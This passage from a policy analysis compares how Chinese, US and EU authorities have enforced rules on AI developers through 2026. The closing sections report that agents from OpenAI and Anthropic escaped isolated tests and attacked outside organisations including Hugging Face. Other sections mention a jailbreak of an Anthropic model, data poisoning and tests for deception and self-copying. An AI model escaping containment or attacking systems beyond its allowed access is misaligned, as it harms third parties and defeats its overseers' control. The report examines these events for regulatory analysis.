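Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, its second in two years. The campaign's targets include disinformation, harm to minors, distortions of classic literature, unregistered models, weak safety reviews and insecure training data, according to the government website gov.cn. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) also mentions threats from AI agents and data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to corrupt a model.

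The CAC announced the first results on 6 July. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, cleared over 6 million posts and removed nine open-source datasets. The summary in MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes all 14,000 products as removed, but the Chinese verb translated here as "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) can also cover milder measures.

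The July notice also cites Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples of good conduct. Huawei, for instance, had begun checking that apps met filing and labelling requirements before admitting them to its store. Such praise takes officials little effort, and other companies can learn from it what they should be doing.

The second phase had covered another 5.61 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). This time the CAC gave examples of offenders but replaced parts of their names with asterisks. Customers would have had to guess which apps to avoid, so these notices do little to impose a reputational penalty. By contrast, the national press named ByteDance's products.

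### How often officials used each sanction

The table covers eight enforcement actions against AI services. Besides those described above, it includes the penalties on four providers reported in MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* and the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content its AI produced. The two phases of the 2026 campaign count as separate actions, as do Shanghai's campaigns in spring and autumn 2025.

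| Sanction | Actions in which it appears | What officials disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory talk | 3 of 8 | Three ByteDance products; no totals for November 2025 or for Guangdong province in 2026 |
| Rectification | 6 of 8 | Mostly no totals |
| Warning | 2 of 8 | Three ByteDance products; no total for November 2025 |
| App removal or suspension of a service | 4 of 8 | 54 apps in Shanghai in autumn 2025; about 2,700 AI agents there that spring |
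| Penalty on an employee | 1 of 8 | ByteDance staff, not named |
| Penalty of an undisclosed kind | 2 of 8 | Three websites in Shanghai, four providers in Chongqing |
| Fine of a stated amount | 0 of 8 | The September notice mentions fines for services that refuse to correct faults |
| Prosecution | 1 of 8 | One founder |

The figure for AI agents comes from TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Regulatory talks are probably more common than the table shows, because officials can hold them without announcing them. The undisclosed penalties in Shanghai and Chongqing may also include fines.

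Even the maximum legal fine could hardly explain ByteDance's cooperation. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, and the maximum fine under that law is about 1/800 of what the CAC had fined Didi over personal data. AI companies can break data rules too. In May 2025 a state cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps, including Zhipu's chatbot and Moonshot's Kimi, for collecting personal data unlawfully, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). A developer might therefore reasonably fear a large fine for mishandling data, but not for leaving off a label.

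Users received far more sanctions than companies did. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in an action against unlabelled AI content. Officials reach these numbers by telling platforms to police their users. A platform loses very little by closing a user's account, so this is one of the easiest ways for it to show that it is cooperating.

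### Whether labelling improved

The campaigns' large removal totals are a poor measure of compliance. The first phase of the 2025 campaign dealt with 3,500 products and 960,000 items, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). In 2026, the equivalent totals were about four times as high for products and six times as high for items. Officials may have searched harder, or companies may have broken the rules more often. The amount of AI content was also rising quickly. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025 at more than 2 billion, 14 times as many as the year before. Removals could therefore rise sixfold even if a smaller share of clips broke the rules.

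A better measure would be the share of AI-generated clips that carry a correct label before and after each action, but none of the CAC's notices on these campaigns includes that figure. The ByteDance case does show that compliance was incomplete almost eight months after the labelling rules began. ByteDance has the engineers to add a label and has dealt with Chinese regulators for years, so it was probably able to comply. It may have expected officials to tolerate the fault, or worried that users would move to an editor that didn't label their videos.

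The November 2025 action was a clear warning to ByteDance, since officials had removed other companies' apps for similar faults. If general deterrence had worked as well as it did among American paper mills, ByteDance would have fixed its labels that winter. Perhaps it doubted that officials would remove an app as popular as Jianying. In April they did not remove it, although they had removed less prominent apps. Zhang's account of favoured companies would predict this weakness.

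There is little evidence on repeat offenders. Zhipu was among the companies cited for collecting too much data in 2025 and among those praised for content review in 2026, but the praise does not show that it had stopped the excess collection, because content review is a separate duty. Shanghai's repeat inspections are more useful evidence because officials went back to check for the same fault.

### Content control and dangerous capabilities

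The September notice describes seven kinds of violation, all concerning content or its promotion. The first is using AI to rework classics such as *Journey to the West* with vulgar plots. Others include fake footage of disasters, imitations of real people's faces and voices, and disturbing cartoons aimed at children, all of which can do serious harm. The rule against reworking classics protects the state's idea of culture but does not clearly make anyone safer.

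The advocacy group Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) goes further and argues that China increasingly builds political requirements into the design of AI systems. The filing tests support this claim, since a developer has to train or filter its model until it refuses the listed questions. The refusal then applies in every conversation where the subject comes up, so it has a wider effect than removing a single post.

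The campaigns addressed security as well as content. In the first phase, officials in Zhejiang examined training data and the risk of data poisoning, and made companies test their models repeatedly after changes. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek had added checks to its data collection to catch malicious samples. Poisoned data and automated malware would worry a safety researcher in any country. The nine datasets removed are few beside the 6 million posts, but one poisoned dataset could affect every model trained on it.

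China has also begun to regulate harms to users that have little to do with politics. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 forbid companies from designing human-like AI companions that encourage dependence or exploit a user's age or illness. A companion service with a million registered users must undergo a security assessment. If officials enforce these rules as energetically as those on labelling, users could benefit a good deal.

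None of the eight actions punished a developer because its model could help someone make a weapon or because the developer might lose control of it. One reason is that the measures behind these actions contain no detailed duties concerning those risks, so officials had little to enforce. Another is that an inspector can find a missing label by opening an app, while finding a dangerous capability takes specialists and weeks of testing. The lack of such cases therefore does not prove that Chinese officials are indifferent to catastrophic risk, but companies have been learning from each case that they get into trouble over content.

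### Safety work without a legal duty

Some Chinese safety work goes beyond what the rules require. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, promising to attack their own models in search of flaws. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing severe risks. It also ran tests that no filing rule required, checking models for abilities such as assisting biological attacks, deceiving people and copying themselves.

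This evidence only slightly weakens the view that Chinese developers attend only to what officials inspect. The alliance has close ties to the industry ministry, and a state-backed laboratory is hardly independent of the government. Developers may also break their commitments, as Zhipu did when it failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. In December 2025 eight e-commerce platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed another set of promises on AI labelling and content review together with the Beijing Consumers' Association. The association had spent three months investigating problems on such platforms, so informal pressure probably played a part.

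MiniMax's blocking of malware is harder to classify. The company has a commercial reason to keep criminals off its service, and Chinese law already forbids helping them. The CAC presented the work as fulfilling a duty, but MiniMax might well have done it anyway.

### Manus and control outside the AI rules

The strongest Chinese intervention in an AI company in 2026 was the order that made Meta give up Manus, which officials issued under the state's power over foreign investment, not under the AI rules. The takeover price was about 1,800 times the largest fine under the Cybersecurity Law, a difference that a developer would notice when deciding which official demands to take most seriously. The order kept a promising developer out of American ownership, but it did not require Manus to make its agents any safer.

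### Tests of labels and models

Researchers could measure the effect of the April order by making the same videos in Jianying, Jimeng and several rival apps that officials had not summoned, then checking the exported files for the visible label and the metadata. They could compare the results with archived videos from before the order. If labelling improved only in ByteDance's products, the order probably caused it. If rivals improved at the same time, they had probably learned from ByteDance's example. A fall in fraud involving faked faces and voices would be better evidence of safety than either result, although many other things affect fraud.

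Researchers could test which risks the filing system reduces by comparing a developer's filed Chinese service with the downloadable version of the same model. They would ask both about banned political subjects and for help with malware or dangerous pathogens. If the filed service refused far more of the political questions but no more of the dangerous requests, filing would be serving the state's priorities while adding little protection against catastrophe. Officials could provide stronger evidence that filing does protect against catastrophe by delaying a popular, politically harmless model until its developer fixed a dangerous capability, and publishing their reasons.

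## What US federal pressure on AI developers has obtained

Chinese technology companies can in principle sue the officials who suspend their services, but they rarely do. American companies often sue the government and sometimes win. If discretionary leverage works only on companies that have nowhere to appeal, it should be much weaker in the United States. Three episodes from 2026 test this prediction.

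| | Pre-release testing | Export-control letter | "Supply chain risk" designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Early access to models for government testers | No foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Consent to all lawful military uses of Anthropic's Claude models |
| **Lever** | None in law, but talk of compulsory review | Licence requirement | Exclusion from Pentagon systems |
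| **Response** | Five developers signed agreements | Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours | Anthropic refused and sued |
| **Known effect on safety** | A few repaired flaws; most results are secret | Anthropic made safety plans that satisfied the Commerce Secretary | Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon can buy elsewhere |

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for dangers to national security. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such tests in August 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so on 5 May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. According to *CAISI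 Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and some of the testing is classified.

Fear of regulation is unlikely to be the only reason the companies take part. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements after President Trump took office promising to remove burdens on AI. Developers also get free help from testers who may know about threats the government keeps secret.

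The newer agreements look more like a result of informal pressure. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Negotiations had presumably started before those reports, but officials had also been worried for some time about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

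### An executive order that disclaims licensing

The White House has also come under pressure itself. In May it invited the heads of five AI companies to watch the president sign an order on reviewing models before release, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had telephoned Trump that morning to object that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, a concern some in the industry shared.

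On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version of the executive order drafted in May. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The draft had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The final text of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order has no provision for testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, although CAISI's agreements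 are broad enough to cover such tests.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, pre-clearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 leaves all their other legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take two models off the market.

The shorter review period makes the scheme more practical. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which developers released six models. With a 90-day review of each, officials would have been reviewing about six models at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

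Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is an obvious reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may become a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there are no public rules for this, and that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers'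 money, check the NSA's standards.

### What the tests have changed

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The count shows that developers grant access, but not that they fix what the testers find. There is at least one public example of a developer doing so. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Those flaws endangered OpenAI's own customers, so it had commercial reasons to fix them quickly. A better test of federal pressure would be a flaw that endangered only people who weren't customers and would take months to fix.

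Such evidence has become harder to find. Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carry out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CAISI is also a weak institution. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned in July. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines the centre's duties. In October the administration planned to have three of CAISI's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers hope that being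 closer to the president will bring the centre influence and money, while others fear that political staff will soften its findings to suit the industry.

A developer that ignored a CAISI finding would break no law, but it might still worry that the finding would reach a more powerful official. In mid-2026, OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, which shows that a request can delay a release. But OpenAI lost only some early sales, and it may have wanted to be cautious with the model anyway.

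### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, the letter required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

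Officials had tried an informal request first. A company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Sacks says the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

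If Sacks is right, Anthropic rejected a request about the flaw and then obeyed an order about it. The government had at least as much power over Anthropic when it made the request, but Anthropic may not have expected officials to use export controls, because nobody had used them this way before. Other developers now know that officials can do this, so they may take the next informal request more seriously.

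The penalty explanation accounts for part of this case, because the threat of prison made the order effective. Wilful violations of American export law carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A manager who left the models running would have taken a serious personal risk that no manager faces under California's SB 53. But in the usual version of the penalty explanation, a company breaks a rule that applies to everyone. Here officials used their discretion to impose a duty on one company overnight, and nobody had accused Anthropic of violating export law before the letter arrived.

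The shutdown was also costly. A developer whose models bring in $10 billion a year in revenue would lose about $490 million in sales if they were offline for 18 days, which is 490 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Anthropic probably lost a smaller share of its revenue because it could keep selling its older models.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely sent an is-informed letter under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

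How well export controls fit depends on what the government meant to control. Model weights are the easiest case because someone can transfer them. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected mainly its foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw. The government could instead treat a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. The broadest reading, that any use of a model from abroad is an export, is the most doubtful. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

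### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he described the letter as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this view, the government acted as a safety regulator should: it received a credible warning from a company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, gave Anthropic a chance to act, and stopped the product when Anthropic did not.

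Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. If so, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have switched models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Critics saw the letter as another step in a campaign against Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

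Neither account is easy to check without the details of the jailbreak, which neither side could safely publish in full. An independent tester with access to both companies' models could have settled much of the argument in a few days. CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Access to Fable returned by the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model over this flaw and now had plans that met the government's demands, so the letter plausibly won some change in its safeguards. Lutnick's statement doesn't establish how much safer Fable became, because it concerned plans rather than test results. The government also wanted to end the dispute quickly, because a long ban on a leading model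 could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

Anthropic did not object to the principle behind the order. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

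### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the Pentagon's demand for looser safety limits. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

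Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

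Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned share listing (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company has an interest in giving a high estimate, but its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so most of a loss that large must have come from other customers, who feared for their own government work or doubted Anthropic's future.

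Anthropic still did not give way. This was a clear failure of leverage, and an unusual one because the government carried out its threat. Anthropic may have refused because the Pentagon provided only a small part of its income and it could survive the loss, because it expected to win in court, or because the company, or staff it needed to keep, cared about the limits. The case is the best evidence so far that a developer will keep a costly safety commitment without state backing, since here the state demanded the opposite. It does not show that developers keep all such commitments, and Anthropic itself was among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause development.

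### Why the government saw a security risk

The Pentagon's argument does not require Anthropic to be disloyal. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic can change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange.

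Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch". Two of the three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington found this irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the military cannot use an old version indefinitely. They read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. In their view, a model that refuses an order during an operation is a risk to soldiers even if its maker meant well.

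The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds. Congress and the courts decide which military actions are lawful, and a private supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from public institutions. A government that disagrees with a supplier's terms may surely buy from someone else.

### Why critics saw retaliation

Besides buying from someone else, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a label that the law associates with sabotage and tried to make other companies cut their ties with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin found unconstitutional retaliation against a critic of the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work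 with Anthropic after designating it, which made little sense if officials truly feared sabotage.

Lin had already provisionally blocked the measures in March. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, made under the 2018 act, while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in the other case. It reached a different result on free speech, accepting that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

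Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage" and so means deliberate, deceptive subversion, not open enforcement of a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the record of Congress's debates shows lawmakers had other threats in mind.

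On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses the Pentagon for skipping the advance notice that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

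The critics have the stronger argument about the measures Lin struck down, because a ban on all business with Anthropic goes far beyond keeping Claude out of military systems. Excluding Claude from those systems is a closer question. A buyer can refuse a supplier's terms, but it does not usually need a finding of national security risk to do so. The courts have so far reduced the government's leverage without removing it, since contractors can work with Anthropic again but cannot put Claude into the Pentagon's systems.

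The outcome for safety is mixed. Anthropic's limits survive in its contracts, but they no longer restrict what the Pentagon does with AI. If the replacement for Anthropic's models comes without such limits, the designation will have made autonomous weapons and mass surveillance easier, even though Anthropic never complied. But soldiers are safer without Anthropic's models if those models really were likely to fail during an operation.

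### What *Vullo* forbids

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on informal pressure, limits some of these methods. The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator in 2018, told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that the state would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The court held that such an offer, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment.

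Officials may still criticise and persuade. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's words and tone, the official's authority over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. A regulator who controls a company's licence can therefore coerce it with a polite suggestion, and an angry speech may not be coercive if the official has no power over the company.

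Hegseth's order to contractors most resembles the facts of *Vullo* among the federal measures against AI developers, since it pressed third parties to abandon a company whose views officials disliked. A request to delay a model because it can write malware is legally much safer for the government, even with an unspoken threat behind it, since it targets what the model can do rather than what the developer believes. The same is true of the export letter, unless Anthropic could prove that the security concern was a pretext.

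*Vullo* thus leaves officials considerable room to use leverage either for or against safety. An official who pressured a developer to drop a safeguard because it was inconvenient, and not because of the developer's opinions, might not violate the ruling. Officials who do violate it may still avoid damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court held Vullo, the official in the case, immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

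Lawsuits are also slow compared with a shutdown. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the appeals court ruled a month later. The export restriction lasted less than three weeks. A developer losing large sums every day may settle with officials long before a judge decides whether the officials had the power to act, so court review does least to restrain the measures that harm a company fastest.

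### What would settle the point

An independent laboratory could directly test the letter's effect on safety by trying the Amazon jailbreak on the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic withdrew, the version that returned, and GPT-5.5. If the jailbreak worked only on the withdrawn version, the letter improved Fable's security and Anthropic was wrong to call the problem general. If it worked on the withdrawn version and GPT-5.5, Fable improved but attackers had an alternative. If it worked on all three, the government obtained Anthropic's compliance but little else.

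CAISI could publish when each serious flaw was found under the testing agreements, when the developer repaired it and whether the model went on sale in between. Developers that repaired flaws only after a hint of compulsory review would be responding to the state. If they made repairs just as fast when officials were paying no attention, the repairs would be a result of the tests themselves.

Other developers' contracts with the Pentagon will show whether its treatment of Anthropic frightened them. If a developer had limits like Anthropic's before March 2026 and dropped them afterwards, that would be good evidence of general deterrence, with the government's leverage discouraging safety limits. If a final court victory for Anthropic then removed the threat and developers restored their limits, the threat was probably why they had dropped them. If they didn't restore them, they may never have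 valued the limits much, or they may still want the contracts.

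## Whether penalties for frontier AI developers work before any is imposed

A Commerce Department letter made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. The AI safety laws of Europe and California rely on the threat of penalties, which is slower. By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California had fined a frontier developer under these laws. The threat could still have changed what developers do, much as the risk of a federal lawsuit led American power plants to cut their emissions.

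### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

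Neither company meant its models to attack anyone, so the threat of a fine could have prevented the break-ins only by persuading managers beforehand to spend more on isolating their tests. Both companies already had legal duties to manage the risks of their models, in California since January 2026 and in the EU since August 2025, but their containment was still not good enough. However, California's fines were small, the European Commission could not yet impose any, and lawyers dispute whether the European duties cover tests.

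### A year of duties without fines

Until 2 August 2026 the Commission could ask providers for information but could not make them answer. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that information requests and access to models would become mandatory only then, according to Pisonero Hernández.

In the meantime the Commission relied on the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting a provider's duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, which shares an owner with the developer xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission had promised signatories lighter scrutiny, so they had something to gain even before fines were possible.

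Signing the code was a poor guide to a company's conduct, however. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Mistral and xAI both received an F, while Meta ranked fourth of nine. The index covers more than the code, so a company could follow the code and still score badly. But if signing had made companies much more careful, Mistral should have scored higher than Meta.

Providers complied less well with a more burdensome duty. The Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, which could help copyright holders decide whom to sue. Many had published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had also not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

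This is roughly what the penalty explanation predicts for a year without penalties. It does not rule out the other explanations, because the Commission also could not shut anyone out of the market that year, and few customers choose a chatbot based on its training-data summary.

### The first compulsory questions

Accounts differ on whether the Commission sent its first formal requests in August or October. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the first ones went out on 24 August. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen that week, confirms the timing. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored a model's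 use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

The public learned some of the names in October. In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

The Commission probably sent OpenAI and Anthropic a general request on 24 August and a further one about the break-ins by mid-October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October, asking for more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Virkkunen had not mentioned those questions in August. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient,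 according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

| | August 2025 to July 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission's powers** | Informal questions | Binding requests, evaluations, corrective orders and fines |
| **Commission's actions** | Dialogue with providers | Requests from 24 August; formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
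| **Providers' conduct** | Most large Western developers signed the code; many published poor training-data summaries or none | OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the requests |
| **Fines** | Not available | None by early December |

By December the Commission had replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is some evidence that the threat of a fine helps, since the companies' voluntary documents had not satisfied officials. But the Commission has not disclosed whether the replies were fuller than those documents, and both companies also had reputations to repair. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The replies may have disappointed officials or been frank enough to justify a case.

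The Commission also had to set up procedures for imposing a fine. Its rules on how to open proceedings, hear a provider's defence and protect confidential information took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. At the start of enforcement, it opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A safety engineer who sees a manager skip a required test can now report it to the Commission confidentially. This makes the Commission more likely to detect violations before its officials inspect anything, but only if engineers know about the channel and trust it.

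### How believable the European threat is

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on large platforms, also threatened technology companies with fines before imposing any. It began to apply to them in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but it fined none of them in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw officials demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. He doesn't measure what the platforms changed, so the precedent is suggestive at best. The law's maximum fine, 6 percent of turnover, is also twice the maximum for frontier AI developers.

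Developers have some reason to doubt that the Commission will fully use its new powers. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar response. But the Commission announced the Google fine knowing that Washington would object.

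The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI and other organisations had urged the Commission to use its powers early. If she is right, developers will judge their risk of a fine largely by how the Commission responds to the summer's incidents.

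### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Both developers' models broke into outside systems during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. In his view, an agent's escape does not mean that the company has put it into service.

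An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply during a test but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources described a second legal theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

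Scannell's reading of the exemption is simpler, since the exemption seems to depend on whether the developer has released the model, not where the damage occurs. But the Commission has the better argument about the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment without having every trial regulated. That justification weakens once an experiment harms people who never agreed to take part.

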